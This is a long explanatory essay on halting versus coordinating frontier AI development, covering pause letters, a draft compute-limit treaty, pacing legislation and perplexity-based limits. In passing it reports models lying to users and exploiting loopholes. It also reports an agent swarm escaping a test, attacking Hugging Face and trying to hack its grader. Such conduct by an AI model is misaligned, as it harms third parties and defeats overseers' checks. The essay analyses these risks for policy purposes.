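# Halting frontier AI development or coordinating the competition: how the costs and benefits are compared

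## What is being compared?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, compete to do that work. Among people who think it is too dangerous at its present speed, some want it to stop, while others want developers and governments to agree on limits and keep building more slowly, under inspection. The two groups agree on much of what is wrong, but disagree about what a delay would achieve, what the world would lose during it, and whether rivals would keep to an agreement.

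A *halt* stops training or research that would make frontier AI more capable. It may last for a fixed time, until some condition is met, or indefinitely. Under *coordination*, development continues, but developers, governments or both agree on how fast frontier AI may advance and under what safeguards.

### Five terms

Developers make a frontier model by *training* it. They run thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. Further training then teaches it to carry out tasks. Proposals for a halt aim first at the training of new frontier models, and many would leave finished models in use.

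*Computing power*, or compute, is the main physical input to AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain that governments could regulate compute because large numbers of chips are easy to detect and count, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. But better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a cap on chips does not by itself stop capabilities from improving.

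*Alignment* is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to new situations, and researchers cannot yet inspect a system's goals directly. Barnett and Scher think a robust solution may take decades, while others hope AI systems will do much of the research.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds itself up. Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, dates a drastic acceleration of this kind to about the summer of 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). As progress speeds up, people have less time to examine each generation of models before the next arrives.

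A *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival. It limits how long the leader can stop without falling behind. A laboratory eighteen months ahead could in principle spend a year on safety work and still be first.

### How the debate began

The public argument intensified in March 2023 with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the time writing shared safety rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs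 about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the central hope was that companies racing one another would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. The institute's staff conceded that the reforms they wanted would take longer than six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at that time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people to any serious degree, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them.

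Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing, among people who all thought AI dangerous. They disagreed about what a pause was. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorted their views into five groups. A *simple pause* stops the companies for six months or so. Nobody in the debate defended it, although many had signed the letter. They objected that companies probably needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway, and that chips would keep improving during the stop, creating an *overhang* that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. A *surgical pause* begins just before AI turns dangerous and lasts almost as long as the West's lead, so if China were two years behind, the West would stop for just under two years. A *regulatory pause* lasts until an agency like the US Food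 and Drug Administration is ready to vet new models. A *total stop* appeals to people who expect advanced systems to fool any regulator. The remaining group wanted no pause, because they thought alignment research was going well or that stopping would do more harm than good. David Manheim, one of the participants, concluded that many opponents had attacked something supporters weren't proposing, and that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values.

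White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that by late 2026 major developers had backed Amodei's call for slower development. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks wanted a pause in frontier training, while the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

### From one company's pause to a global shutdown

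The proposals now in circulation form a scale, running roughly from those that need nobody else's agreement to those that need nearly everybody's.

A *unilateral pause* is a halt by one developer or country without a promise that others will follow. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, describes two versions in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In the first, a developer is "burning a lead", which means it slows down only while it stays ahead. In the second, a developer drops out of the race and accepts that it will fall behind, perhaps because it refuses to take part in something that could kill everyone. It can still publish safety research for those who continue.

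In a *coordinated temporary pause*, the leading developers stop together, as the 2023 letter proposed. Barnett and Scher envision a pause of months to years, which would allow time to set up a more durable arrangement.

*Pacing* slows capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training". Companies would take longer to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so.

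A *verified slowdown* is an agreement between states to develop AI slowly, with inspection or monitoring to detect cheating. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in 2026, recommends one between the United States and China. Under this agreement, superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. The aim, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is to have companies in several countries "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence".

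The most restrictive option is an *indefinite global shutdown*. Barnett and Scher define their version as "a coordinated and collectively enforced moratorium" on both training and deploying dangerous systems. It would last as long as safety required, potentially for decades.

Under that definition, "halt or coordinate" is a slightly misleading way to put the choice, because states cannot bring about a global halt without coordinating. For either a halt or a verified slowdown, they would have to agree on what to prohibit, find the chips, monitor their use and settle how to respond to a violation. The two can also happen in sequence. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States might stop first and use its lead to negotiate an international halt. If the lead is small or absent, they add, China would have to stop at the same time.

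The real differences are whether capability may keep rising, who decides, and what ends the restraint.

| Option | May frontier capability rise? | Who decides? | What ends the restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | Only among rivals | One developer or one government | Its own judgement, or a rival catching up |
| Coordinated temporary pause | No | The leading developers, or governments if they fail to agree | A date or an agreed condition |
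| Pacing | Yes, more slowly | Developers, with outside evaluators and perhaps regulators | No single end point; each advance waits for safety work |
| Verified slowdown | Yes, within agreed limits | The states in the agreement | Evidence that justifies the next step, or the collapse of the deal |
| Indefinite global shutdown | No | A coalition of states or an international body | A finding that development can safely resume |

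The amount of agreement an option needs does not determine whether it allows capability gains. Of the four options, a lone company's pause needs the least agreement and a worldwide shutdown needs the most, but both stop capability gains for whoever takes part. Pacing and a verified slowdown need an intermediate amount of agreement and let the gains continue.

The question of who decides is easiest to answer within one country, because national governments already have the power to regulate companies. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic that they could use it to restrain all the developers under their jurisdiction at once. No international body has that power over states. Creating one might reduce the danger from AI, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of his main worries about any international scheme.

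A halt could end on a set date, which is simple to check but has no connection with safety, or when a safety condition is met, which someone has to judge. In a September 2025 statement that has gathered 134,015 signatures, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Carlsmith uses "red-lighting" for stopping dangerous development and "green-lighting" for approving it once it is safe enough, and he thinks a workable scheme probably needs both. He would prefer rules that apply afresh at each level of capability to one long pause after which the race resumes. Under such rules, a shutdown with an approval body is similar to a slowdown with the power to stop. They still differ in how strong the evidence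 must be before the next step, and in whether researchers get more capable models to study while they gather it.

### The race as the baseline

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist. This is the *uncoordinated race*, in which developers and states advance as fast as competition drives them. The race continues if there is no halt or agreement, so either option has to improve on it.

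Whether a slowdown looks acceptable depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a verified slowdown a 10 percent chance. The slowdown looks reckless compared with a world without risk, but it removes two thirds of the danger compared with the race. If the race is the baseline, the next question is whether a halt would remove more of the danger and what would be lost by halting.

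Benefits need the same treatment. A halt forgoes the cures and growth that safe superintelligence might bring only if the race would have ended well. The certain loss from a delay is time, and the ten years in *AI 2040* are measured against the race it predicts. The world would also still be at risk without AI. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent, and the chance that a world without AI would end in ruin or steep decline within a century at more than 50 percent. These are one person's guesses, with no model behind them, and the second is very pessimistic. Still, anyone who favours a long halt needs an estimate of the risk without AI, even if it is much lower.

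How much a halt or a slowdown improves on the baseline also depends partly on which race one expects, since the current one may not last. Barnett and Scher use "Light-Touch" for a world like today's, where private companies compete and governments mostly stand back. They say it brings economic benefits quickly and is the easy default, but they rate its risks of misuse and of losing control of AI as high. They also doubt that it can last, since governments will want a larger role once AI affects national security. One possible successor is a US government project racing for dominance. In their ratings, the risk of misuse falls to low under such a project, while the risks of war and of lasting authoritarian rule rise to high.

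### Three questions

People arguing about these policies often fail to separate three questions: how good a policy would be if it worked, how likely governments or developers are to adopt it, and what happens if they try it and fail. "China would never agree," for example, is an objection about the second question, not the first. Carlsmith, who treats the questions separately, thinks a delay of several years would probably be justified under an ideal form of restraint that bound every relevant actor and that people could start and stop rationally. He is much less sure that serious international restraint will happen, or that a real attempt at it would do more good than harm.

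A rough formula shows how the answers combine. Let *a* be the chance of adoption, *w* the chance that the policy works once it is in force, and *V* the value of each outcome. Leaving aside the cost of campaigning, pursuing the policy is worth

*a* × [*w* × *V*(works) + (1 − *w*) × *V*(fails)] + (1 − *a*) × *V*(race)

This exceeds *V*(race) whenever the part in square brackets does, however small *a* is. A low chance of adoption is therefore not, by itself, a reason to prefer the race. It matters when two policies require the same limited political effort, as they do for people choosing between a shutdown and a slowdown.

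Much of the 2023 dispute was about *V*(fails). Nora Belrose, who argued against pausing, predicted that people would set up illegal laboratories, that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries outside the pause, and that companies would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. If she is right, a pause that fails in these ways is worse than the race. Manheim thought that most treaties do some good even when they miss their aims, which would make a partial failure better than the race.

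Barnett and Scher's ratings mainly address the first question. They rate a halt that is already in place as having a low risk of loss of control of AI, misuse and war. They list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, and in 2025 they accepted that the political will for one was missing. They mainly asked for an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later if governments decide to.

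A slowdown also has a substantial chance of failing. The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction, and the modelling in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that its deal would dissolve or degrade badly before 2040 at about 50 percent. So a large part of the plan's value depends on how much alignment research people would have finished if the deal broke down, and how many chips would be available for a renewed race.

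The three answers also affect one another. Carlsmith points out that governments have less reason to sign an agreement they expect to fail. A country that treats its rival's refusal as certain may also help cause it.

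## What do advocates of a halt count as its costs and benefits?

Advocates of a halt count avoiding human extinction as by far its largest benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods and understanding. Soares (2026) is slightly more cautious in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calling extinction "the most likely outcome".

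Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the same institute, that a developer could end up with a system that is very good at pursuing a goal the developer never intended. Models are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks, but nobody can say with certainty why a trained model made a particular choice, or edit its weights to give it a chosen goal. If a system with unintended goals were capable enough to overpower humanity, it might kill people to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of goals that leave out human survival. The hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that powerful, when people can no longer recover from a mistake.

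As evidence, Scher and colleagues cite easier problems that developers have failed to solve. Users can still get around models' safeguards with prompts, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that current training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but weaker evidence that a much more capable system would kill everyone, a claim that depends more on theory.

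The case for a halt does not depend on near-certainty of extinction. Soares describes a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, as mainstream among AI researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower chance. Outside the institute, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent, which is a personal judgement, like the other estimates.

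Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent risk is already far too high. They note that regulators in fields such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The comparison supports drastic action, but to justify a halt, advocates also have to show that milder measures would leave too much of the risk in place.

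### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted their preferred treaty article by article, with best guesses for the numbers. Its parties would promise not to build superintelligence. Because nobody knows how far off it is, they would also give up work that brings it materially closer. The United States and China would form an executive council that acts only by consensus. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

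The limits on training apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
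| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Smaller training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping AI chips together in a cluster | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owners must keep them in a declared facility, open to monitoring |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a banned run on a small undeclared cluster would be very slow. The ban is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But people could keep using existing models, factories could keep making AI chips under monitoring, and the technical body could exempt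 work on things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

The most unusual part is a ban on research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. The ban is a response to better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues report have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. If that continued, after a little more than four years a training run of 10²² operations could achieve what takes 10²⁴ on the day of signing. Anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could complete such a run in a week. A single advance can also cut the computation sharply, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think it is necessary here. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of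 people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and whistleblower programmes.

Algorithmic progress has already weakened the draft treaty's compute limits, which Scher and colleagues chose for the algorithms of mid-2025. If efficiency has kept improving threefold a year, a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in late 2026 achieves roughly what took five times as much computation in mid-2025. That would match the computation used to train gpt-oss-120B, one of the near-frontier models the limit was low enough to exclude. Governments adopting the treaty now would need a lower limit for the same effect.

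As a first enforcement measure, countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage or military force. This assumes that inspectors and intelligence agencies can find hidden projects, which is a major open question.

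The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it, including that alignment researchers have been solving problems for years, that there is an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence, and that strong controls on misuse are in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They want a treaty that permits a long halt, which leaders could shorten if the work went well.

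### Grace's argument from unequal stakes

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still worry about regulating it too much. Katja Grace, who has led surveys of AI researchers, thinks they have the priorities wrong. The argument in Grace (2026), *Live disagreements with people around me*, runs roughly like this:

1. Unchecked AI development could well end in a catastrophe that nobody can undo.
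2. Regulating too much, or regulating badly, mostly means slower progress.
3. If people stopped AI development, they would very probably start again before an extremely long time had passed.
4. The loss from too much restraint is therefore tiny compared with the loss from too little.
5. So stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop too much.

The case for a halt depends most on the claim that development would restart, at least among people who already agree about the danger. If a halt could easily become permanent, too much restraint, like too little, could deprive humanity of most of its future. The comparison would then depend on how likely each mistake was.

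A rough formula makes this clearer. Let *r* be the amount by which a halt reduces the chance of extinction, *q* the chance that the halt never ends, *V* the value of a future with safe superintelligence, *U* the value of a future without superintelligence, and *D* the cost of waiting. A halt is worthwhile if

*r* × *V* > *q* × (*V* − *U*) + *D*

If the halt cuts the risk by 10 percentage points, and we leave *D* aside, even someone who thought a future without superintelligence was worthless should accept up to a 10 percent chance that the halt would be permanent. Someone who thought that future half as good as the alternative should accept up to 20 percent. Grace's conclusion therefore holds even with some doubt about whether development would restart, but not with much doubt if the halt removes only a little risk. *D* may not be small, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Yudkowsky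 and Soares, emphasises that people now alive will die while they wait.

Grace compares refusing to halt because AI might never restart to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out, in case you can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters think, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks people with this worry assume that the present generation is much more capable of acting than future ones. Her argument is persuasive up to a point, but it relies on common sense, not evidence from technologies that governments have halted.

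wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, disputes exactly this point. The pseudonymous writer thinks AI progress depends on steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. Investment needs momentum, and the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed how easily markets take fright. A pause would therefore probably cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. But this is a better argument for a slow restart than for no restart. If chips kept improving, training would keep getting cheaper until somebody could afford to try again.

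Development would be harder to restart after a treaty like the 2025 draft than after a loss of investor confidence alone. Under the draft, governments would ban the relevant research and could limit chip production, and either the United States or China could veto a higher training limit.

Grace's argument is also in some tension with the draft. The profit and rivalry that make a permanent halt unlikely also make it hard to maintain a halt for the decades that alignment research might need. Advocates need a halt that lasts long enough for the research to succeed and then ends.

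### The benefits and the accepted costs

Advocates of a halt count survival as its main benefit. They expect a halt to secure it by giving researchers time to work on alignment without competitors forcing them to release the next model. How much researchers could learn without more capable systems to study is disputed, but Scher and colleagues would rather have too much time than too little.

A halt would also give governments and the public time to decide what they want. Scher and colleagues think world leaders would need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if alignment turned out to be easy. They expect some people to support a halt for these reasons alone.

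Advocates also count keeping options open as a benefit, because people can still build superintelligence after a halt but can't regain control of a misaligned one that has escaped. Scher and colleagues add that halting is easier if done early, because chips are not yet so widespread and governments probably don't have large secret AI facilities.

Advocates of a halt acknowledge that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, the United States would lose its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that governments could abuse the powers they would need to track chips, monitor training and watch researchers.

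They respond to that last cost by arguing that the race is worse. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. This reply is most relevant to readers who are less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, since nobody would become a dictator if superintelligence killed everyone. For people who think alignment may succeed, the concentration of power is a separate reason to wait.

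Some advocates of a halt do address the benefits of AI, which critics often accuse them of ignoring. In *Stop!*, the investor Geoff Ralston (2026) agrees that advanced AI could save lives and that stopping might cause short-term economic pain. He replies that developers can still build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Businesses have also only begun to use the general models that already exist, so much of the economic gain from them is still to come.

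These replies reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. A specialised system may be a poor substitute if medical progress needs AI that can reason across many fields. The research restrictions could also slow specialised work, since larger training runs would need an exemption or approved methods. Neither Ralston nor Scher and colleagues put a figure on the lost benefits when discussing them. They propose accepting a delay in some medicines and some economic growth in exchange for a better chance that people will be alive to enjoy them.

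### Why not slow down and keep going?

Advocates of a halt think an agreement that lets capabilities rise leaves the main danger in place. Under such an agreement, someone has to decide when the next model is safe enough to train. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, and that regulators know no more than developers do about aligning very advanced AI. Even if everyone complied with the agreement, a model approved under it could still escape control.

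Scher and colleagues see two problems with relying on AI systems to do the alignment research. First, early human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance but be more dangerous to build. Second, researchers would need either systems that were already aligned or a way to get honest, useful work out of systems that weren't. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but still call it "an irresponsible gamble".

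Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that as AI becomes more valuable, companies have more to lose from stopping and more reason to lobby against it. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and probably by more, because capability gains are easier to measure. If someone in a garage can eventually do work that once took a team of PhDs, governments will find it much harder to catch secret projects. Dickens acknowledges an important counterargument, that people may demand a halt once AI starts taking their jobs. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, but a plan to stop later depends on public anger outweighing commercial pressure.

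Events since 2025 have made the advocates' case for a halt more urgent, but a halt would now also mean giving up more. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how companies train new ones. If Amodei is right that AI-led research has already sped up progress drastically, a halt that left the best current models freely available might no longer be enough. Restricting those models would also weaken Ralston's reply that the world could keep the benefits of the AI it already has.

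### The duty not to take part

Some arguments for stopping do not depend on adding up costs and benefits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop, and you need "a damn good reason" to carry on. Ralston tells AI developers that humanity's future "is not yours to gamble with". The complaint is partly that developers would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it.

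The writer Scott Alexander coined the term SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for a position he opposes. On this view, a company that understands the alignment problem must stop even if its rivals continue. Its employees should quit, including those who work on safety, and a country should restrict AI even if others won't. Alexander supports a global pause, but worries that such demands would weaken the more careful developers if no pause came. Mowshowitz also disagrees with him about whether stopping alone would have good consequences.

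A duty of this kind makes other people's likely actions matter less. In a cost-benefit comparison, an engineer whose employer would replace them immediately may achieve little by resigning. Scher and colleagues mention Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race partly because he believes it would happen without him. Someone who accepts the duty would say this is no excuse, just as a hired killer is not excused because the client would have found somebody else.

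In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) gives another reason to distrust the calculation. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. If enough happy AIs could outweigh the loss of humanity, a utilitarian could accept a gamble that nearly everyone else would refuse. A firm duty not to endanger everyone would rule out that gamble, however large the promised benefit.

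In practice, though, the duty and the calculation are hard to separate. Mowshowitz is not a strict believer in moral rules, and a "damn good reason" could override his presumption against building. An employee might argue that a careful company lowers the overall risk by staying at the frontier. Judging that claim requires estimating what would happen if the company stopped. The presumption still matters because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

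A stricter version of the duty would allow no such excuse, but it would still need some estimate of the risk, because almost any powerful technology has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and nobody thinks that is enough to forbid them all. The duty is much easier to defend at Irving's 50 percent, or even at 10 percent, than at one in a million. The duty also applies most directly to the people building the technology. A government that wants to stop others by sanctions or force needs a further argument, either from the consequences or from its duty to protect its citizens.

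The two ways of thinking differ most clearly when an agreement reduces the danger without removing it. In the earlier invented example, a verified slowdown cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to 10 percent. Someone comparing outcomes would count that as a very large gain over the race, while someone who accepts the strict duty could welcome the agreement and still refuse to work on the AI it permits.

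## What do advocates of coordination count as its costs and benefits?

Advocates of coordination think the world can get most of the benefits of advanced AI and avoid most of the danger if competitors slow down together. The most prominent recent proposals come from the heads of AI companies, who know the technology well but also stand to make a great deal of money if development continues.

### Amodei's three steps

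The acceleration from AI-led research and an attack by OpenAI's agents persuaded Amodei in 2026 that the industry had to slow down. A swarm of the agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

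Amodei's plan begins with *embedded evaluators*. Each frontier company would give outside specialists, such as the testing group METR, employee-level access. These evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Companies have little reason to honour an agreement to slow down if they can't tell whether their rivals are honouring it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and by November it had begun working with evaluators.

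In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warns that some of the most useful forms of this coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. The controls protect the lead that allows American companies to slow down, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, because they give China reason to suspect that pacing is meant to keep it behind.

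The order of the steps is open to criticism too. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that if the risks are as large as he thinks, governance can't be limited to one coalition. The institute wants the United Nations to start work on verification, and it wants a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems. That body would have a better claim to bind everyone, but governments would probably need longer to create it, and Amodei is worried about the next year.

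### From a plan to a law

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation built on five principles:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The frontier as a whole must advance at a controlled pace.

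Risk assessments, audits and evaluators mostly produce information about a company's conduct. A reckless company could continue unless someone could act on the findings. The speed limit and the general pacing rule restrict development itself, so they account for most of the safety benefit that Amodei expects from slowing down, and most of the cost. They are also harder to write into law, because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies and legislators would have to decide how much to allow.

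Under voluntary promises, a company that spends an extra three months on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. A law would also remove this weakness by requiring both to take the extra time.

### Why Amodei rejects a halt

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

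The worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that also binds China, since nobody would then be building first. The remaining concerns are whether China would sign and whether it would cheat. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard argues that a slightly better model would not obviously bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This is awkward for Amodei, whose own case for pacing depends partly on the chance that developers lose control.

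Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any delay in AI development, including the pacing Amodei recommends, has the cost of postponing such cures. This cost favours pacing over a halt only because pacing should postpone them by less.

Amodei differs most from advocates of a halt in believing that safe development is possible. He thinks developers can change the chance of disaster, which depends on how carefully they train their models, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism without really arguing for it. Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to align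 a superintelligence, and would say that care cannot make up for that.

Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed safe development was impossible. This promise has some value, but it depends on a company recognising that it can't develop its main product safely, and then stopping while its rivals continue.

OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever made a similar case against stopping in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They argued that the benefits were enormous, that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year, and that more and more groups were trying to build it. They said stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail.

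### OpenAI's proposed limits

By 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman were writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They still call it imperative to build smarter AI, but they want laboratories to agree on limits to how far it may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

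*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. Someone who accepts this has a reason to limit capability even after researchers solve alignment.

Any such limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

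perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If it gives each of them one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call the pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the scientific case for coordination. He thinks most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data, so perplexity should give early warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. He expects more transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI,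 such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is about right if each laboratory decides for itself when to loosen the limits, but too harsh if an outside body decides.

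### Is perplexity a good yardstick?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Models learn much of their skill at coding and science this way, and perplexity does not measure that skill. A limit on perplexity alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that this has alignment problems of its own.

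There is strong evidence that perplexity leaves out much of a model's capability. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, writes that OpenAI's figures also show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. It would restrict more now because pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

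Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier of those models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A year under the cap would produce about as much progress as six months without it, with a range of four to nine months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to those companies. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict, so the slowdown could be smaller.

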